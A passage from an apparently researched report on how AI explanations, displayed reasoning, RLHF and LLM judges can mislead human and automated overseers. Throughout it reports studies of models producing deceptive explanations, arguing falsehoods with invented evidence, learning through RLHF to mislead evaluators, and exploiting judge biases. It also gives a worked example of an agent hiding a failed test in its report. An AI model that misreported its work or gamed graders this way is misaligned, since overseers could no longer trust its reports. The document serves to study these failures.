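Accuracy alone can hide a failure. The engineer made 70 correct decisions without explanations and 79 with them, simply because accepting more answers pays when most answers are right. If the system is right with probability *p*, and an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same amount *δ*, the share of correct decisions changes by

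$$p\,\delta - (1-p)\,\delta = (2p-1)\,\delta$$

This is positive whenever the system is right more than half the time.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed this problem in earlier research. They list eight studies in which people did better with an AI's help and explanations, but the AI would have done even better alone, so anything that made people follow its advice more often would have improved their results. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people scored 51 per cent alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87 per cent.

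Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test, with help from AI systems that predated chatbots. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words that had influenced the AI's verdict, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument. People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but they did no better with explanations than when they were shown only how confident the AI was. The explanations tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, with little net change.

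### Written explanations from language models

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, such as one about the number of Neptune's moons. Some participants had no help, some read ten passages from Wikipedia, and some read a verdict and explanation from ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5. Those without help were right 59 per cent of the time, those with the passages 73 per cent, and those with the explanations 74 per cent. People took about one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half with the passages.

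ChatGPT misjudged 22 per cent of the claims. On those, people who read its explanations were right 35 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for people with no help and 54 per cent for people given the passages. People spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, which suggests that they weren't very suspicious of the wrong ones.

By the test above, though, people who saw ChatGPT's explanations did better than people without help. Those without help happened to agree with ChatGPT's verdict on 61 per cent of the claims it got right and 51 per cent of those it got wrong. Those who saw its explanations agreed on 87 and 65 per cent, so *D* was 22 points rather than 10. The gain is uncertain because each group had only 16 people. The explanations also may not have caused it, because no group saw ChatGPT's verdicts without them.

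In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) separated the length of an explanation from its content. Their 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was right. With ordinary explanations, participants gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers were higher for the right answer about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The models' outputs therefore contained useful information about their uncertainty that the explanations didn't convey.

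In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with a single sentence stating how sure the model was, a difference too small to show that length did harm. People could better tell which answers to doubt when the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, such as "I am not sure" when that probability was low. They still couldn't supply better answers, because few of them knew the subjects.

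### Explanations written for false answers

An explanation can mislead more effectively when it is written to mislead. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because..." for false headlines. They showed 1,192 Americans either news headlines or trivia. Participants rated each statement's truth from 1 to 5, saw an AI's verdict with or without an explanation, and could then change their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong.

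Wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs even when no explanation was given. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably less misled. People who said they knew more about a false headline's subject were, if anything, more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

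Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 to 0.40 points. That is weaker evidence that falsehood persuades better, because people may already lean towards the truth, which would leave an honest explanation less room to change their ratings than a deceptive one. The comparison was also not preregistered.

People believed false headlines less when the explanation would not have supported the verdict even if it were true. An overseer can look for that kind of flaw without outside information, but that check won't expose a valid argument that rests on invented facts. Checking facts is not easy even for researchers. One of the paper's trivia examples labels an explanation deceptive although it correctly says that an aircraft's black box is painted bright orange.

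Participants rated the AI's ability, benevolence and integrity at the end. But each had seen both honest and deceptive verdicts, so the ratings can't show whether people thought worse of a system that deceived them.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

The four experiments by Costello and colleagues do allow that comparison, because each participant talked with a model that argued only one side. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Nine in ten of the theories were false. The table gives the average change in belief after a model argued for the theory, and the share of the model's supporting claims that an automated fact-checker rated false.

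| Experiment | Model | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,092 people) | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| 2 (814 people) | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| 3 (818 people) | Standard GPT-4o, instructed to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| 4 (1,272 people across four models) | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| | Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
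| | GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

In the first two experiments, a model that argued against the theory lowered belief by 12 to 13 points, so the false side was about as persuasive on average as the true one. But the true side produced more large shifts in the first experiment, where 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

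People preferred the model that misled them, but not by much. In the first experiment they gave its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for the model arguing against the theory, and gave it 6.15 out of 10 for new information, compared with 5.14. Agreement with the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the case for the theory and 0.37 after the case against. The gap is small, and in the second experiment it was not statistically significant. (The paper's analysis of all four experiments together gives the better ratings to the model arguing against the theory. That contradicts its abstract and may be a slip.)

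The rating closest to a judgment of honesty was about bias. People rated the two models as about equally unbiased, although in the first experiment more than a quarter of one model's supporting claims were false, compared with 12 per cent of the other's. They failed to notice that the misleading model was less honest, and thought its arguments were better.

Correcting participants' beliefs worked well. After hearing the case for a theory, participants learned that the model had probably misled them, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. However, the correction came straight after the conversation, from a model that had the full transcript and instructions to look for falsehoods. An overseer misled by a system usually doesn't know there is anything to correct.

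Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less persuasive when arguing for the conspiracy theories, but barely changed how persuasive it was when arguing against them. This was partly because the model declined to argue for the theory in about 15 per cent of conversations, and in these it often ended up arguing against the theory as it brought in accurate facts. Its arguments were also weaker when it did comply. Even without this instruction, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations where it was told to argue for it and allowed to invent evidence. The other three models in that experiment mostly argued for the theory as instructed.

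GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points under the accuracy instruction. Costello and colleagues attribute this partly to paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, as in the refund report.

### Persuasion by quantity

A model's advantage in an argument may come largely from how much it says. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader without knowing which. In the first three, the persuader argued for a position on a British policy issue. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, changed opinions by 8.2 points more on a 100-point scale than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, four of them world champions. In the fourth, participants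 could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and talking to a canvasser by about 7 pence.

Coaching the debaters to face the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap only slightly, but making the AI write as briefly and slowly as they did closed it. Under that limit, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. These are correlations between group averages, and the limit also changed speed and length, so the number of claims may not be the cause. The findings are still consistent with the result on long explanations, which also raised people's confidence without improving their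 judgments.

This study is one of the few that asked about honesty directly. Participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and that rating had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of inaccurate claims, so it was almost useless for identifying who had told them falsehoods. The feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

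Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline may not help an overseer who has to approve a release the same day. But the researchers had told these models to persuade. Most systems under review have no such instruction, though training that rewards convincing answers could have a similar effect.

### Showing users a model's reasoning

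Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and products often show users a summary of it. Readers tend to take this text as a record of how the model reached its answer, but it may not be one. The text could still help them if it contained visible doubts and mistakes.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people use an AI's displayed reasoning sensibly when they know something the AI doesn't. In their experiment, 752 people decided which job candidates to hire, first alone and then after seeing a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the second half, participants also saw a rating of each candidate's personality. This rating mattered more than any other factor in who was a good hire, and the researchers told participants that the AI didn't have it.

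In the second half, participants agreed with the AI 77.3 per cent of the time without the reasoning, 81.3 per cent with a short version of it and 81.7 per cent with a long version. Knowing the personality rating improved their accuracy by 18.2 points without the reasoning, 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. People still made good use of what they knew, so "crowds out" is a strong description of a loss of two or three points. But the reasoning increased their deference in the situation where they had been told to reduce it.

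Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. They gave high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them could not solve, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. The last column of the table, *D*, is calculated from the two columns before it.

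| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Explanation of why the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that full reasoning made people accept answers whether or not they were correct. Their figures don't support the second conclusion. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones, so it helped people tell them apart, as the two-sided explanation did. With 25 people in each group, chance could account for much of either gain. The clearer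 advantage of the two-sided explanation is that people accepted fewer wrong answers, which matters most when a wrong answer could do serious harm. Si and colleagues also found that arguments on both sides reduced reliance on wrong explanations, but people who read them were no more accurate than people who read the Wikipedia passages.

Participants were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They called the one-sided explanation helpful 83 per cent of the time and the full reasoning only 56.5 per cent. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers, although about half were wrong.

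Readers are especially bad at noticing missing steps in reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a single moral judgment about a picture and a short text, with step-by-step reasoning by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. The researchers had added a contradiction or an invented detail to some of the reasoning, and removed an important step from some of it. When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 69 per cent of readers said yes if it had a contradiction, 66 per cent if it had an invented detail, and only 39 per cent if it was missing a step. Since 15.5 per cent also reported an error in sound reasoning, some of those 39 per cent were probably guessing. People reading an agent's report at work, without being asked to look for errors, would presumably notice even fewer omissions.

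Confident wording cut the odds that people reported an error by about two-fifths but had no clear effect on how much they said they would trust the system. Overseers can therefore become less watchful without saying they trust the system more, and a survey of their opinions would miss the change.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Despite these results, explanations may sometimes help. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, argues that earlier experiments overlooked differences in how hard tasks are to do and how hard explanations are to check. People have little reason to check an explanation if that takes as much work as doing the task, but if it takes much less, they will check it and rely less on wrong answers.

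Suppose an AI system says that 8,633 is not a prime number. Finding that out by hand is tedious, but if the system adds that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone can confirm it with one multiplication. A route through a maze, a completed sudoku and a bug report with an input that crashes the program can also be checked directly. In all of these cases, a wrong answer can't come with an explanation that passes the check. The case for a conspiracy theory is harder to check, because a model can produce plausible support for either side and the listener would have to research each claim to find out which side is right.

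Most of the tasks in this section don't meet the condition. The exam candidates couldn't follow the physics well enough to find a mistake. Verifying ChatGPT's account of Neptune meant going back to the Wikipedia passages, which was the slow work the explanation was supposed to save. Citations can shorten that work by pointing to the right passage, but only if the reader opens it. The research summary in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that access to sources may help people identify incorrect answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the source gives weak support.

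Which format makes checking easier also depends on the task. In *Graphionale* (2026), diagrams of a model's reasoning made its errors more visible in verbal problems, and people's confidence became better matched to its accuracy. In visual problems the diagrams had the opposite effect, and people spent less time on them than on text (28 seconds compared with 37). In both cases people preferred the less helpful format, so a company that chose explanations by user satisfaction would have chosen the wrong one. People found the diagrams more demanding and less satisfying in verbal problems, and more engaging in visual ones.

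The format of the reasoning may hardly matter when answers are easy to check. *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of reasoning displays, used simple questions with clear answers. Its participants judged 17 of 18 answers correctly from the raw reasoning text, the same number as with the better of two visual displays.

The refund report could have met the condition if the agent had listed all 200 tests, each with its result and a link to its log entry. The engineer could then have counted the results and seen that one test had failed. If this cut the time for a check from five minutes to one, and catching a misreport still saved an hour, the rate of misleading reports above which checking is worthwhile would fall from one in twelve to one in sixty. It would then be worth checking the agent that misreports one task in twenty.

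Such a list would help the engineer judge whether a report is accurate and complete, but it wouldn't make the agent's values any easier to check. If the agent said it had left out the failed test to keep the report short, the engineer could confirm that the report was short but couldn't tell from the log whether that was the real reason.

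## How training and automated grading reward convincing answers

A rater who overrates a polished report while a model is in training not only misjudges the report but can also change the model. The usual way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answer that people rate highly. If raters regularly mistake polish for honesty, RLHF can make the model's conduct worse by teaching it to write more impressive reports instead of more candid ones.

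### From a rater's choice to a reward

RLHF has three main steps. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts those choices. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its answers get higher scores.

Reward models commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

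$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of winning. An answer that scores 1 point higher has a 73 per cent chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

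Suppose the agent in the refund case could write either of two reports. Report A is polished and hides the failed test, so it has 3 points for polish and 0 for honesty. Report B is plain and discloses the failure, so it has 1 point for each. Raters care about both qualities, but more about honesty:

$$r = 0.5 \times \text{polish} + 1.5 \times \text{honesty}$$

A scores 1.5 and B scores 2, so A wins σ(−0.5), or 38 per cent, of the comparisons. If polish also makes a report seem more honest, so that perceived honesty is honesty + 0.5 × polish, both reports seem equally honest, at 1.5 points. A then scores 3.75 and B scores 2.75, so A wins σ(1), or 73 per cent, of the comparisons. The halo exactly cancels B's advantage in honesty, so raters choose as if they cared only about polish.

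A much weaker halo effect would still put A ahead. If each point of polish adds *k* points of perceived honesty, A's lead is 3*k* − 0.5, so A wins most comparisons once *k* exceeds one-sixth. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how a small error in perception can reverse a preference when the two answers are close.

The halo is also hard to detect in the data. With *k* at 0.5, the raters' choices fit the formula 1.25 × polish + 1.5 × honesty, but raters who judged honesty perfectly and valued polish more would make the same choices. A reward model that reproduces the halo will therefore predict the choices best. Hiring more raters who share the halo doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 73 per cent more precise.

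Training then rewards the model for exploiting this error. The halo effect cuts the extra polish a model needs to make up for losing one point of honesty from three points to 1.2. If polish is easier to produce than results good enough to report honestly, the model will learn to produce polish.

Sometimes raters can't see the failure at all. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of a ball, because it looked like it was grasping the ball. Their approval made the misleading movement more frequent, without the system needing any model of what the raters believed. A later mathematical proof showed that when raters see only part of what an agent does, as when they never open the test log, RLHF can favour hiding failures and wasting effort on making good work look good.

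### Assertive answers and overlooked errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how an answer's tone affects raters. They gave language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. The tasks were summarising news articles, describing products and explaining how to do things. Crowdworkers, instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked the errors in each answer. The researchers then checked a subset of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

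| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors and misjudged which answers had more of them. The researchers found half as many errors in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones, but the crowdworkers found about three times as many. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong, which helps to explain the researchers' figures but not the crowdworkers'.

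The researchers' verdicts are an imperfect standard, because the researchers designed the experiment and expected assertiveness to matter. But only a very large bias in their checking could have produced the whole gap. They expected complex language to have a similar effect, but it made no clear difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

A separate part of the study found something closer to a halo effect. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt. The swap made the answer irrelevant but no less factual, and the instructions said to judge relevance and factuality separately. Crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in these answers, perhaps because they decided an answer was bad and then assumed its facts were wrong too.

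Other crowdworkers gave the answers an overall score, as raters do in training. More assertive answers tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68, though good answers may simply sound more assertive. Factual errors lowered the score much less than refusals did. Llama 2, the only model in the study trained with full RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. This is only weak evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models differed in many other ways.

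The crowdworkers judged accuracy and quality, not honesty. Training on scores like theirs could still affect a model's honesty. If raters see more errors in cautious answers, a model that admits uncertainty will lose comparisons to one that bluffs.

### RLHF and evaluators' mistakes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people on the output of small models before and after this kind of training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

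Wen and colleagues used two rewards for question answering. The general reward was based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and the task-specific reward was based on people's earlier judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

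The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. All of them earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew which version of the model they were judging.

| Reward in training | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they approved | Change in overall approval |
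|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, general | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Question answering, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, but evaluators approved them more often. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They made more mistakes after training even though they looked just as hard. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The effect therefore differs from the loss of vigilance that a good track record can cause.

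The evaluators' comments suggest why. Before training, the model's invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or absurd, and its arguments sometimes contradicted themselves. Afterwards, the evidence looked relevant and the arguments were consistent. In one case, evaluators trusted an answer because it quoted statistics, which the model had invented. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading it. One of its programs passed all four tests an evaluator wrote, but only about 27 per cent of the full set.

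To test whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues trained other models with rewards given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, while evaluators' approval rose slightly or fell. Evaluators' tendency to approve wrong outputs grew much less than under the original rewards. How misleading the models became therefore depended on what was rewarded, not just on the training method.

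For question answering, however, the better reward differed in two ways: it was accurate, and it ignored the argument, so the model gained nothing from arguing well. The model's arguments were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure. A reward for being both right and persuasive might have had a different effect. The programming result is easier to interpret because both rewards depended on tests and one used more of them. In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better.

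### Faults in the experiment

The question-answering result has a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. It therefore couldn't check whether an argument matched the passage, and could reward it only for sounding right.

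The model in training also usually lacked the information it needed, because the code cut the passages too short. According to a check by GPT-4o, about 86 to 88 per cent of them no longer contained enough to determine the answer. The model could therefore learn to be persuasive but not to be right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, it learned to choose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

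The researchers then repeated the experiment with the general reward, giving both models the full passages and replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which also reasoned step by step. Accuracy now rose along with the reward during training, from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed close to 50.

Chandna and colleagues go too far when they say that the missing information entirely explains why the reward rose while accuracy fell in their repeat of the original training. When they removed the information again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance without falling, so the change of model or the step-by-step reasoning must have made some difference. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, so it isn't known whether people would find the corrected model's wrong answers more convincing.

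In correspondence with the critics, the original researchers defended the design as a realistic picture of supervision with limited information. That fairly describes some supervision, since raters often lack the time to read a long source. But the paper had presented the setup as ordinary RLHF and didn't mention these limits. The experiment shows that training a model on a reward that can't check the passage can make the model more convincing to people who have the passage. How often this happens when developers give the reward model adequate information can't be determined from this experiment.

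The programming result is less damaged. The study's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable ones. But the reward came from running the programs, so it partly reflected whether they worked. Nobody has repeated this part of the study with the faults corrected.

### Evidence from later models

Chandna and colleagues accept that training for approval can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from feedback from users rather than paid raters. Users may be easier to please than paid raters because they have a stake in the answer and usually aren't looking for errors.

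The clearest failure in a widely used product was sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how such behaviour can grow, in which a bias in the preference data skews the reward, which then shifts the model's behaviour. The halo affected the refund reports in the same way.

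A flattering answer, though, pleases users by appealing to what they already believe, while a polished one pleases them by making the system seem competent. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) is closer to the second case. It tested models before and after RLHF for empty rhetoric, weasel words (vague terms that avoid a commitment), unverified claims and paltering, as in the refund report. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of responses received the top rating for satisfaction, an increase of 48 per cent. All four kinds of misleading language also became more common in the same tests.

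This result supports the worked example better than the study by Wen and colleagues does, because it covers paltering. But it shows only that satisfaction and misleading language both rose after the same training, not that raters were more satisfied because they thought the model was honest. They may have preferred positive, definite answers without considering honesty.

### Language models as judges

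Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another model's outputs. Judges rank competing models and can also provide the reward in training. Fatigue doesn't affect their grades, but they may have learned from human writing and ratings to associate certain phrases or formats with good answers. Studies of judges measure a machine's verdicts, so they aren't direct evidence of what human overseers believe.

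Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on answers to 576 prompts about dangers such as misinformation and self-harm. They added a phrase to an answer and asked the judge whether the original or the altered version was safer. One addition was an apology saying the chatbot could not respond. In their example, the apology comes before tweets claiming that aircraft spray the public with secret chemicals. The apology doesn't make the tweets less harmful, so the judge should call a tie.

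The table gives results for seven of the judges. A score of +100 means the judge always preferred the altered version, 0 means no overall preference, and −100 means it always preferred the original. The last column shows how many percentage points an apology added to a model's share of wins in a more realistic test, where the judge compared answers by two different models.

| Judge | Apology | Invented source | Offer of more help | Apology, realistic test |
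|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | −10 | −14 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | −4 | 0 | +13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | −16 | +10 | +10 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | +66 | −19 | +5 | +6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | −4 | −17 | +4 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −48 | −4 | −8 |

An apology in an answer shifted the judges' preferences by up to 98 per cent. Safe answers often begin with an apology, so the judges had probably learned to treat one as a sign of safety. In these answers the apology was untrue, because the chatbot said it could not respond and then did. The judges credited the wording of a refusal without checking whether the chatbot had refused. An overseer might similarly credit a model's good moral reasoning without checking its conduct.

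The apology had much less influence in the realistic test, where the answers differed in other ways. When two texts are nearly identical, a judge has little besides the apology on which to base a choice. The 98 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an apology would change the outcome of a real comparison, but a shift of 10 to 15 points could still reverse the ranking of two similar models.

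One of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's additions, which they called "halo", was a closing question asking whether the user needed anything else. They included it partly because of the halo effect in people. The question had little effect, as most judges moved by less than 10 points, some of them against it, and no judge moved by more than 2 in the realistic test. This is weak evidence about the halo effect in general, because a stock offer of help hardly makes a system seem more competent. The invented source was closer to a sign of competence, and judges either ignored it or marked answers down for it.

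Larger models weren't consistently better judges, and the judges that agreed most with human raters weren't always the least affected by the added phrases. A judge can agree with people because it detects harm or because it detects apologies, and the two are hard to tell apart when most of the safe answers in the test contain apologies.

### Style above factuality

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked four judges to rate models' answers for correctness, safety, completeness, conciseness and style, and to give an overall verdict. Across the models, the average correlation with the overall scores was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety.

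Those correlations can't show that style caused the verdicts. A judge that liked an answer for its content might have praised its style as a result, just as the students who liked the Belgian instructor also liked his appearance. So Feuer and colleagues altered one model's answers and measured how far its score fell.

| Change to the answers | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
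| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge clearly penalized these changes of tone more than the factual errors. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the sarcasm affected the whole answer while the error affected only one fact. The small penalty for bland wording also shows that judges don't punish every weakness of style heavily. Still, a confident answer with an important error might leave a user worse off than a rude but correct one, even though the judge scored the rude answer lower.

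The study also uses knowledge to measure honesty, so its results are evidence about judges and accuracy. They don't show whether a judge would notice concealment.

### Newer judges

Some of these biases have shrunk. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for longer answers in any of the 21 models it tested, across 541,000 judgments. But it also found that simple agreement rates made the judges look much better than they were. Correcting for chance agreement lowered their scores by 33 to 41 points. Some judges were very consistent only because they kept favouring the answer in the same position.

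*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that formatting biased AI judges more than length or position did. Each of five judges compared two answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. A score of 0 means the judge had no preference, and 1 means it always chose markdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10.

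Markdown may make an answer easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to choose between the answers in 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57 per cent of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. Two people are too few to establish what readers prefer, but the gap for most judges is large. Three of the judges also clearly preferred longer answers, which conflicts with the near-zero figures for the 21 models. The two studies used different models and tests, so a developer can't assume that any judge is free of the bias.

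When Claude acted as a judge, asking it to reason step by step before its verdict reduced its preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49. It also raised Claude's accuracy from 74 to 87 per cent on questions where one answer was clearly better but the other looked attractive. The models tested were leading ones in 2025, and newer ones may do better. However, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which tested 12 kinds of bias, found that even strong judges remained susceptible to several.

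A judge can also keep the same verdict when it should change it. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare this to a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly consistent. They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the material. The verdict should have stayed the same when an edit changed only the wording or format, and changed when an edit altered how far the claim went. Human annotators decided which edits made a difference.

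At a comparable setting, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 per cent of the edits that shouldn't have mattered, but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of those that should have. All seven judges were better at detecting when a claim covered more cases than when it became more certain. For example, a judge might detect that "may improve performance in this basin" had become a claim about all basins, but miss a change to "substantially and consistently improves performance".

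This matters for judging honesty because agents sometimes oversell their own work in this way. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues also missed errors in confident answers, so replacing them with these judges would make grading cheaper without removing that weakness.

Developers check judges against human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used test. Chen and colleagues also found that a simple program could predict 67.4 per cent of those votes from the surface form of the two answers alone. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often on this test without assessing the content, though some of the votes may have been for answers that were both better written and more accurate.

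When a judge's verdict is the reward, training can expose weaknesses in the judge that no tester has thought of. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that don't. Models trained with the reasoning judges scored higher under a separate, stronger judge. But with enough training, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, learned to write in ways that exploited weaknesses in much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1, so a high score from a stronger judge doesn't prove that the answers are better.

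### Juries of several judges

A jury combines the verdicts of several judges, which helps when they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, their majority verdict will be wrong 10.4 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but still 20 per cent of the time if they all make the same errors.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that juries agreed better with people and were less sensitive to added phrases, particularly when the researchers chose members with those phrases in mind. Even the best juries remained sensitive to the phrases. Most judges liked apologies but Command R disliked them, so their biases could partly cancel in a jury. Formatting bias would be harder to reduce this way, because all five judges that Soumik tested leaned towards markdown. Soumik also cites earlier work in which adding perspectives strengthened some biases.

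Chen and colleagues argue that a method can make judges agree more without making them better at detecting when a claim has changed. If every member of a jury misses that a claim has become too certain, the jury will approve it unanimously. A developer would do better to test candidate jurors on pairs of reports that differ only in whether they disclose a failure, and choose those that detect the difference.

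## When competence is and is not evidence of good values

An overseer who judges a system's values more favorably because it is competent makes a mistake only if competence is weaker evidence of good values than the overseer assumes, or no evidence at all. Whether that is so depends on how more and less capable models behave, and on how often a model with bad values would behave well during testing, so surveys of people's opinions can't settle it.

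### How much a clean record is worth

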